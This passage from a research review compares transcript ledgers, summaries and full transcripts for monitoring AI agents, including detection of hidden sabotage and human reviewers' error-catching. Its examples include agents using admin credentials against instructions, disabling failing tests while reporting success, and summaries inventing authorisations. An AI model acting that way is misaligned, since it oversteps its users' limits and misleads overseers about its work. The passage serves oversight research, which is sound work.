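The table shows how well each method ranked the transcripts, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a transcript that breaks the rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last column is for a list of tool calls and identifiers that a script extracted by fixed rules.

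| Rules | Narrative ledger, 12B reader | Structured ledger, 12B reader | Full transcript, 12B reader | Full transcript, 31B reader | Script's list, 12B reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.802 |
| SHADE-Arena, paraphrase | 0.891 | 0.862 | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.800 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | 0.777 | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
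| τ-bench, paraphrase | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.932 |
| τ-bench, combined facts | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.496 |
| τ²-bench, single action | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| τ²-bench, paraphrase | 0.966 | 0.917 | 0.816 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

The 12B model did at least as well with the narrative ledger as with the full transcripts on all eight sets, and the improvement was statistically significant on four. On SHADE-Arena's combined rules, it scored 0.777 with the ledger, while a model more than twice its size scored 0.713 with the full transcripts.

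That lead over the larger model comes mostly from one rule, the ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, where the ledger scored 0.840 and the larger model 0.630. The larger model did much better on τ-bench's two combined rules, which required counting orders and adding up payments, though its task was also easier there because the transcripts are much shorter. The ledger seems to help most when the relevant facts are few and scattered through a long text.

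Even the highest-scoring method missed many violations. With thresholds intended to keep false alarms to 10% or less, the narrative ledger caught 60% of the violations of SHADE-Arena's combined rules. From the full transcripts, the larger model caught 45% and the smaller one caught 6%.

Rewording the rules without tool names hardly affected the scores from narrative ledgers, probably because ledgers already describe actions in the everyday words that a rule uses. It lowered the scores from full transcripts, and on τ²-bench the 12B model's score fell from 0.971 to 0.816. The ledger reader also followed small changes to a rule fairly well. When two versions of a rule had opposite correct answers, it got both right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for the 12B model with the transcript and 92% for the larger one.

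The 12B model did better at rereading when it had to list the relevant actions before deciding. Once the researchers excluded answers that ran out of space, its results did not differ significantly from those with the ledger. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating the actions from everything else, and the ledger stores the result so that no one has to repeat the work.

Suppose that writing a ledger takes *W* tokens, checking a rule against it takes *r*, and checking a rule against the transcript takes *R*. The total for *k* rules is *W* + *kr* with the ledger and *kR* without it, so the ledger is cheaper when

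*k* > *W* / (*R* − *r*)

For SHADE-Arena, *W* is about 31,900 tokens, *r* about 2,100 and *R* about 30,000. The ledger uses more tokens than rereading for one rule, but fewer for two or more. Eight rules take about 49,000 tokens with the ledger and 240,000 with rereading. As the number of rules grows, rereading approaches fourteen times the ledger's token use. The saving disappears if all the rules are known at the start. When the researchers gave a model ten rules at once for another set of transcripts, rereading used about as many tokens as a ledger and was about as accurate.

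Reading the ledgers would save a person time too. The narrative ledgers for SHADE-Arena average about 1,900 tokens and take around six minutes to read, while the median transcript takes well over an hour. But only models read the ledgers in this study.

### Recipients, amounts and files

The details that these rules depend on usually rank low in a discourse tree. Suppose an agent reports, "I've sent the contract for signature. It went to the client, the client's lawyer and an address I found in an old thread." The second sentence is an Elaboration of the first, so a short summary would leave it out, even though a rule about recipients depends on it. A good ledger puts the action and its recipients in the same entry, and it has an entry for every action, including those the agent didn't mention.

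The writer models didn't always manage this. In one case, the structured ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount needed to check a spending rule. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 successful actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The narrative ledgers kept that detail with its action in 71% of cases, and the structured ledgers in 30%. Fine-tuning the writer raised the structured figure to 57%. Most of the losses came from repeated actions that the writer had reduced to a count, such as "14 meetings". A writer model can therefore bring back the problem of emphasis by treating the tenth purchase as less informative than the first, even though the tenth may be the one that broke the rule.

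The researchers also removed sections from the fine-tuned structured ledgers to see which ones the reader needed. Removing the list of actions lowered the score on single-action rules from 0.901 to 0.685. Removing the opening summary, the section most like an ordinary summary, did not lower the score, which was 0.907.

Other ways of shortening the transcript did worse on the same type of rule. The table gives results for 100 SHADE-Arena transcripts. LLMLingua-2 is a general-purpose text compressor that deletes words.

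| What the 12B model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| Narrative ledger | 0.882 |
| Full transcript | 0.881 |
| Narrative ledger, cut off at 1,600 tokens | 0.818 |
| Script's list of tool calls and identifiers | 0.802 |
| Concise summary of the request and the agent's actions | 0.743 |
| LLMLingua-2, four times the length of a ledger | 0.739 |
| LLMLingua-2, the length of a ledger | 0.513 |

When LLMLingua-2 compressed the text to the length of a ledger, the result was almost useless. LLMLingua-2 is also extractive, but it isn't designed to favour an email address over any other string. The experiment didn't include a discourse ranking, which would keep whole clauses and so read much better, but isn't designed to favour the address either.

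The same model wrote the concise summary and the narrative ledger. The summary scored well below even the ledgers cut off at 1,600 tokens, most of which stopped in the middle of an action. Part of the gap may be due to the summary's tighter length limit. But the instructions also differed, since the summary was meant to describe what the agent did in general and the ledger was meant to record each action with its details.

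### Where ledgers lose the evidence

The ledgers did much worse on 159 transcripts of agents operating a computer. Given a single rule that described the hidden side tasks in general terms, the 12B model scored 0.770 from narrative ledgers and 0.896 from full transcripts. Most of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which made up about 15,000 of the roughly 17,000 tokens in an average transcript. The researchers examined 20 side tasks that the model had caught from the transcript but missed from a structured ledger. In eight, the ledger lacked the evidence. In another six, the model overlooked evidence that was in the ledger, so better ledgers would solve only part of the problem.

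In τ²-bench, the customer can change settings too, and the ledgers often recorded these changes without attributing them. This led the reader to blame the agent for what the customer had done. One rule forbade the agent to turn on international roaming. In 14 transcripts that complied with this rule, the narrative ledger recorded a roaming change by the customer without attributing it, and the reader flagged 12 of them as violations. It flagged none of the other 247 compliant transcripts.

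Rules about what a message said were even harder to check. For two such rules, one about sharing private information and the other about acting without a request, the same reader averaged 0.559 with the narrative ledgers and 0.685 with the full transcripts. When using the ledgers, the reader gave the lowest possible suspicion score to 36 of the 43 violations of the privacy rule. Knowing that the agent had emailed a colleague didn't help when the violation was in the body of the email.

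These failures are less surprising because the narrative prompt has no instruction to record the contents of messages or to separate the agent's actions from the customer's. The writer doesn't need to know the later rules, but someone still has to decide which kinds of fact the ledger should contain. Sparck Jones saw the same weakness in fact extraction, although choosing kinds of fact is much less restrictive than choosing the questions.

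An overseer with only a general suspicion has even more reason to go back to the transcript. When the reader model had to look for covert sabotage in SHADE-Arena instead of checking an explicit rule, it scored 0.560 from the structured ledgers, barely above chance, and 0.680 from the full transcripts. The larger model scored 0.751 from the full transcripts.

Giving the reader the full action log along with the narrative ledger doesn't reliably improve the score. Adding the log raised the score to 0.878 on the computer-use transcripts but lowered it from 0.777 to 0.691 on SHADE-Arena's combined rules. Putting the log before the ledger recovered about half of that loss, so the order of the material matters as well as its length.

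In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success by combining a compressed transcript with the full one. A trained model reduces the transcript to 16 vectors, which help a second model find the evidence of risk. The second model also reads the full transcript, because compression discards details. This method was more accurate than the alternatives on three safety benchmarks. However, people can't read the vectors, so it doesn't give an overseer a shorter text to check.

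Any fact missing from a ledger will be missing from every later check. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep the transcripts and have a person review the transcript itself before any serious decision. They didn't test agents that deliberately try to make the writer leave something out.

### Statements the source doesn't support

A written record can also contain things that never happened. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested three language models on summarizing clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers. Across 1,800 summaries, unsupported claims were the main type of failure for all three models.

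The ledgers seem to have been mostly accurate about names and numbers. An automatic check matched 82% of the values in SHADE-Arena's narrative ledgers, such as addresses, dates and amounts, to the corresponding transcripts. The researchers examined ten of the unmatched values and found that all ten were errors by the checking program, but they left about 1,800 unexamined. They also checked 200 unmatched amounts in ledgers from the fine-tuned writers and found that 31 had no basis in the source.

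Statements about permission are harder to check because they contain no value to search for. In one example, a fine-tuned writer noted in the ledger that the transcript doesn't show the user's request, but then wrote that the agent "was authorized to gather information" and to send a reminder. The writer had inferred the permission from the agent's own behaviour, so an overseer who relied on that statement would be treating the agent's actions as evidence that they were authorised.

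*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measures how often this happens in handoff summaries. Agents on long tasks run out of room for their history, so they write a summary, drop most of the history and continue from the summary. Chu gave two small open models synthetic office and coding tasks, with a separate list of what the agent was allowed to do. The table shows how many summaries in the main follow-up contradicted that list.

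| Model | Summaries | Invented a restriction | Invented an authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates may be higher, because the AI judges read only summaries that a simple program had flagged. The judges were also sometimes wrong. A human who checked 60 items from an earlier run agreed with them on 78%.

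In one case, Ben Mehta had approved a renaming and then withdrawn his approval. The summary reported the approval and a condition attached to it, but not the withdrawal. Chu ran the next stage of the task four times from this summary, and the agent carried out the renaming twice. When Chu replaced the false approval with neutral filler, the agent never carried out the renaming. Across two sets of such cases, replacing the false approvals reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu pooled these sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

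An invented authorisation could make a violation look acceptable to an overseer, and an invented restriction could make an innocent action look like a violation. Chu's rates can't be applied directly to ledgers, because the agent writes a handoff summary as its own plan for continuing, while a separate model writes a ledger with instructions to record facts. Still, the summaries show that a model writing a factual account can easily slip into stating rules.

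Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' system prompt with one saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. On new tasks, this reduced the share of summaries with an invented restriction from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. A ledger writer might benefit from a similar instruction to mention permission only when quoting the person who gave it.

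### What copying prevents

Copying prevents some of these errors. In Chu's development tasks, most of the invented restrictions seem to have begun as guesses in the agent's reasoning, such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". One summary turned a requirement like this into a next step, which was to request approval. An extractive summary would have kept the word "might", so an overseer could have recognised the guess.

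Copying sentences from the source wouldn't necessarily have helped with Ben Mehta, because a program could copy the sentence in which he gave his approval and leave out the one in which he withdrew it. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) sorts such problems into five types. Two involve references, as when a copied pronoun seems to refer to the wrong person or to nobody. Two involve discourse, as when omitting a qualifier changes a claim. The fifth covers any other selection that misleads even though the source supports every sentence.

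Copying also preserves the agent's false claims, whereas a ledger writer with access to the tool results might notice, for example, that no test ran.

An overseer reading an extract can trust that the agent wrote these words, but has to find out what is missing and whether the claims are true. With a ledger, the overseer also has to check whether the second model described the transcript correctly.

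Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, report that models searching transcripts sometimes claim to have found content that clearly isn't there. They recommend making the model cite the relevant passage, for instance by line number, which reduces these false claims and lets a person check the rest. Each citation in effect attaches a small extract to a generated statement.

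Citations don't show what a summary leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype that provides citations and also checks for omissions. A model lists the key facts in a deposition (a record of sworn testimony), with the page and line for each. The program then compares a summary with this list and shows the user which facts are missing or only partly present. The model can still overlook a fact when it makes the list. An overseer could similarly compare a list of an agent's actions with its final report to find actions the report doesn't mention.

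### Ranking the prose and recording the actions

An overseer can use different methods for different parts of a transcript. Discourse ranking suits the agent's prose, which has an argument to follow. The actions have no such structure, so a plain record suits them, and a program can often generate much of that record without a language model.

A record written for checking can work well. The script's list in the results above came first on the rules about single actions in both τ-bench and τ²-bench, and it was the cheapest record. Its lead on τ-bench is partly unfair, because the script could read tool calls that were missing from half of the transcripts given to the models. On τ²-bench it had no such advantage and still did slightly better than the larger model. The script did worse than the narrative ledger on SHADE-Arena, where the logs don't store what the agent passed to each tool.

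The script didn't help with the rule about recipients the user hadn't mentioned, where it scored 0.480, because its list leaves out the user's messages. The obvious remedy is to add those messages to the list in full, since they are usually short and it is especially important that a second model not paraphrase what the user asked for. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test this, but they did test the user's messages with a complete action log, which was almost as long as the transcript.

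To see what each record would add, suppose the user had told the billing agent to use only the service account. The database then refused that account, and the agent copied the records with the admin credentials.

| Record | Entry | What the overseer still can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Short ranking of the agent's report | "I moved the billing records" | Which account the agent used |
| Script's list | Copy table; account: admin; 48,210 rows; succeeded | Whether the user allowed that account |
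| The user's message, copied | "Use only the service account" | What the agent did |
| Narrative ledger | "The database refused the service account, so the agent logged in as admin and copied 48,210 rows" | Whether the second model's account is right |

The script's entry and the user's message are enough to establish the violation, and neither contains any generated text. The narrative ledger adds the order of events, which might affect how seriously the overseer takes the violation.

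*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system with a similar division, though it produces a graph rather than a ledger in the sense used here. A program uses fixed rules to parse the session into records of messages, tool calls and results, and keeps links to the original transcript. A model then groups these records into units of work and phases of the task, and adds labelled links between them showing, for example, that a test checked a change or that a result supports a claim. An overseer can start from a claim in the agent's answer and follow the links back to the file or output behind it.

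Kim and colleagues point out that the records deserve more trust than the groups and links, which are a model's interpretation. Their interface shows how the model built the graph, so a reviewer can tell a mistake by the agent from a mistake in the tracing. They demonstrate the system on a data analysis and a coding task, but don't measure whether it helps people find problems.

The parsed records also have limits. If an agent writes a program that changes 50 files and runs it with one command, the list may contain a single uninformative entry. The computer-use results show that files and outputs can contain a lot of evidence, so a model would have to read them and describe them, with citations.

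Discourse ranking could still help organise such a record, since each top-ranked claim in the final report could link to the actions that support it. The overseer would then look through the actions that no claim links to, which would include the admin login even if the agent had never mentioned it.

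## What readers catch in a compressed record

A ranking or a ledger helps oversight only if a person makes better decisions with it. Several 2026 studies measured how many errors people caught when checking an agent's work. None used a discourse ranking, but their results suggest which parts of an overseer's job a shorter text can make easier.

### Problems in a short text

People miss errors even when there is little to read. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to write single functions with the help of a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, and the participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's function for reconciling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

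Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect or not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

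Length explains little of this, because each task involved one function. Participants also went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, though in 23 of these they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

In about half of the tasks, the participant never had the key evidence. A good summary could help by including that evidence, but it would help less when people have the evidence and misread it. Skill also seems to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

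### A better display and the same errors

Web-browsing agents often show users a list of steps, with a short summary after each group of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) studied how well people check such a list in Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web agent. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

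In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. In one, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

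The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and two of the three answers shown with each display were wrong.

| Display | Content | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A paragraph justifying the answer, with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
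| Specification | The requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so some of the differences may be due to the tasks. But the participants' explanations suggest that the display also mattered. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An RST summary of an agent's report could have a similar effect, because it too keeps the main steps and drops details.

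For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the original list of steps. Selecting a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The table shows the judgements by outcome, with counts calculated from the published averages.

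| Outcome | Old display: judgements | Old display: confidence out of 7 | New display: judgements | New display: confidence out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Accepted a correct answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. The whole gain came from two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected. They caught the wrong answers faster, though, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271.

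The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less sure of it when it was wrong. With the new display, they were just as sure of wrong answers as of right ones, so their confidence no longer helped identify errors. There were only 11 wrong acceptances with each display, and the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The green ticks beside the requirements may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the new display by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. An extractive summary also repeats the agent's false claims, so its neat appearance might make readers too confident.

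### When the reader has a question

Better displays seem to help more when people know what they are looking for. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that sorts an agent's transcript into views such as a timeline, a feed of actions and a list of files. Eight participants answered questions about what agents had done on two research tasks, using the new interface for one and an existing dashboard for the other. They got 93% of the questions right with AgentGUI, at 90 seconds per question, and 80% with the dashboard, at 145 seconds. One participant's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for some of the gap in accuracy.

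The researchers wrote the questions and told participants where to find the relevant kind of information, so the study measures how quickly someone can look up a fact. Looking up facts is a large part of an overseer's work, but the study doesn't measure whether the overseer would have thought to ask about them.

In some jobs, the questions are fixed in advance. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment. Court staff in Los Angeles then have about four minutes to check a case file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that recommends a decision on each requirement and cites the passages that support it.

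In a test of the assistant, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Two groups worked through the same list of requirements, but only one saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. That group was 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Its confidence was only 2.2 points higher out of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant. This pattern is much better than the one in the web agent study.

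The gains were largest where a reviewer would otherwise have to search many pages for a fact. There was a 62% drop in errors about how much was owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Both groups had the list of requirements, so the experiment can't show how much the list helped.

Most of the improvement again came from fewer false alarms. Going by the published rates, the assisted students made about 75 more correct decisions out of 1,428. Only eight of these were extra defects caught, as the assisted students found 75 of the 89 defects and the unassisted students found 67. Six of the eight concerned a single requirement, that the company must not request more than it had originally claimed. But the unassisted students were already far stricter than the real court, so an assistant might help court staff catch more extra defects than it helped the students catch.

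Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that a program could also use importance scores to highlight the top-ranked clauses in the full report, so that "now that I have disabled two that were failing" would remain visible beside "all tests pass".

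An overseer can ask questions about a record without having a list of them beforehand. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had a research agent's work written up as a paper and planted errors in it that misrepresented the results. Eight people had an hour to find the errors. Four had the paper and the agent's code. The other four also had the full record of the research and an "audit agent", a model that answers questions about the record and can rerun analyses.

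The group with the audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors. The other group reported 21, one of which matched. Each group had four people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, and part of it must come from having access to the record, regardless of who searches it. Still, this is the clearest sign in these studies that people can catch more errors when they have help with checking.

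In a related experiment, Queen and colleagues asked models to find altered claims in three agents' reports by checking the reports against the agents' records. One alteration removed a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three models that checked this report missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Models usually did better with inflated numbers, such as one that seven of nine models caught. These are only a few cases, but a missing qualification may well be harder to spot than a wrong figure because the remaining text looks normal.

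### How short a summary should be

A summary that is long enough to use may be too short to check work against. An experiment from 2026 compared these two uses, with weak language models standing in for overseers. The researchers generated 48 artificial languages. For each one, a strong model read 100 worked translations, inferred the grammar and summarized it within a token limit. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary either to translate new phrases into English or to judge whether a given translation was correct. Every model also had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey the grammar.

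Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the most useful summaries. With these, Gemma's accuracy at translating peaked at 43% with a 150-token limit, then fell by about seven points as the summaries got longer. The researchers think the longer summaries contained the same rules in more words, which made the rules harder for Gemma to apply. Gemma's accuracy at checking translations rose to 77%, where guessing would give 50%, and levelled off at around 300 tokens instead of falling.

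One possible reason is that a translator has to apply all the relevant rules, while a checker only has to notice the one that the translation breaks. Each wrong translation in the experiment broke a single rule, so a summary that left out that rule would have been little help. An overseer is in much the same position as the checker, because any fact in a long report could be the one that matters. A limit chosen to make a summary easy to act on, as when an agent hands off work to its successor, could therefore be too strict for oversight.

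The result may not carry over fully to people, who, unlike Gemma, can get bored or skip to the end. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study complained about how much there was to read, even with the improved display. People's accuracy at checking might also start to fall beyond some length, and choosing a sensible limit for an overseer's summary requires measuring where that happens.

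The researchers also warn that the most useful summary might sometimes leave out rare rules because they confuse the reader. They didn't see this in their own results, but it would be a serious problem in summaries of research, where a rare finding can be very important. A discourse ranking increases the risk because it tends to drop conditions, and writers often state exceptions as conditions. In one of the languages, a noun that is the object of a verb takes the prefix "donu-" when it refers to an animal. If a summary dropped that condition, it would say that every object takes the prefix.

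Opus's best summary helped Gemma more than the complete rulebook the researchers had used to generate the languages. They attributed the advantage to clearer wording, which an extractive summary can't provide. But Gemma did best with both the summary and the 100 examples it was based on, translating 50% of the phrases correctly, compared with 43% with the summary alone and 40% with the examples alone.

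Being good at a task didn't make a model good at explaining it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of the phrases correctly, yet its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 worked examples, while Opus's helped as much as all 100. An agent that does its work well may still report it poorly, so it could make sense to have a different model write the overseer's summary.

### The missing test

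A limited search found no study that gave human overseers summaries ranked by RST. The closest precedents are from 1994. *Abstract Generation Based on Rhetorical Structure Extraction* (Ono, Sumita and Miike) describes a program that shortened Japanese texts by deleting whole sentences, starting with those separated from the root by the most satellite relations. For technical papers, abstracts about a quarter as long as the original kept 51% of the sentences that readers had marked as key and 74% of those they had marked as most important.

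That tests agreement about main points, as do the comparisons with general-purpose summaries. The group also built a document search system. In *A Full-Text Retrieval System with a Dynamic Abstract Generation Function*, Miike, Itoh and colleagues (1994) recorded how quickly and accurately people could use its abstracts to judge whether documents were relevant. This at least involves a decision, but one that is unusually favourable to a ranking by main points, because a reader can tell that a document is about databases without knowing which account an agent used.

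A direct test would give overseers the same agent outputs in four versions and ask whether they approve the work.

| Version | What the overseer reads | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | The final report and the transcript | How many problems people catch with everything available |
| RST summary | The top-ranked clauses of the report | Whether brevity makes up for the clauses that the ranking drops |
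| Ordinary summary | A model's summary of the report, equally long | Whether the discourse tree does better than a simple request to summarise |
| Ledger | A model's record of the actions in the transcript, equally long | Whether a record written for checking does better than either summary |

Some outputs would contain a planted problem, and its rank would depend on the wording. One version of a report could mention the disabled tests in a nucleus ("I disabled two failing tests so that the suite would pass"), and another could mention them in a satellite, as in the billing report. The fact is equally serious in both, so any difference in how often people catch it would come from its position. A third set of problems could appear only in the transcript. Hand-drawn trees would be best for a first test, because with a parser it would be hard to tell parsing mistakes from weaknesses of the ranking.

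Since nobody can catch a dropped problem without opening the report, the experiment would mainly show whether people notice more of what remains. Suppose overseers catch a share *a* of all problems in the full record and a share *b* of the problems that survive in the summary, and that the summary keeps a share *s* of all problems. If nobody goes back to the source, the summary is better only when

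*s* > *a* / *b*

If people catch 40% of the problems in the full record and 60% of those left in the summary, they catch more overall with the summary only if the ranking keeps more than two-thirds of the problems. The ranking could keep that many if agents put most problems in main clauses, but not if they put most in qualifiers.

Participants should have to say what the problem is, so that a vague suspicion doesn't count as catching it. The outputs without problems would show how often each version leads people to reject good work. The researchers would also record how long each decision takes and how often people open the source. They should compare confidence separately for correct and mistaken approvals, because an average would have hidden the most worrying result in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study.

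Each participant could read 16 outputs, four in each version. In each set of four, one would have a problem in a nucleus, one would have a problem in a satellite and two would have no problem. A study needs about 97 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 40% and 60% of problems. This design would therefore need roughly 100 participants, or more to cover the problems that appear only in the transcript. Most of the studies of agents' work had between eight and 36 participants. The outputs would also have to be short enough to read in full in perhaps 15 minutes, so the results might understate the benefit of compressing much longer ones.

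Half of the outputs in this design have a problem, which would probably keep people more alert than they are at work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. But if vigilance fades that quickly, an overseer who approves good work all day will catch fewer problems than participants in this design would, whichever version they read.
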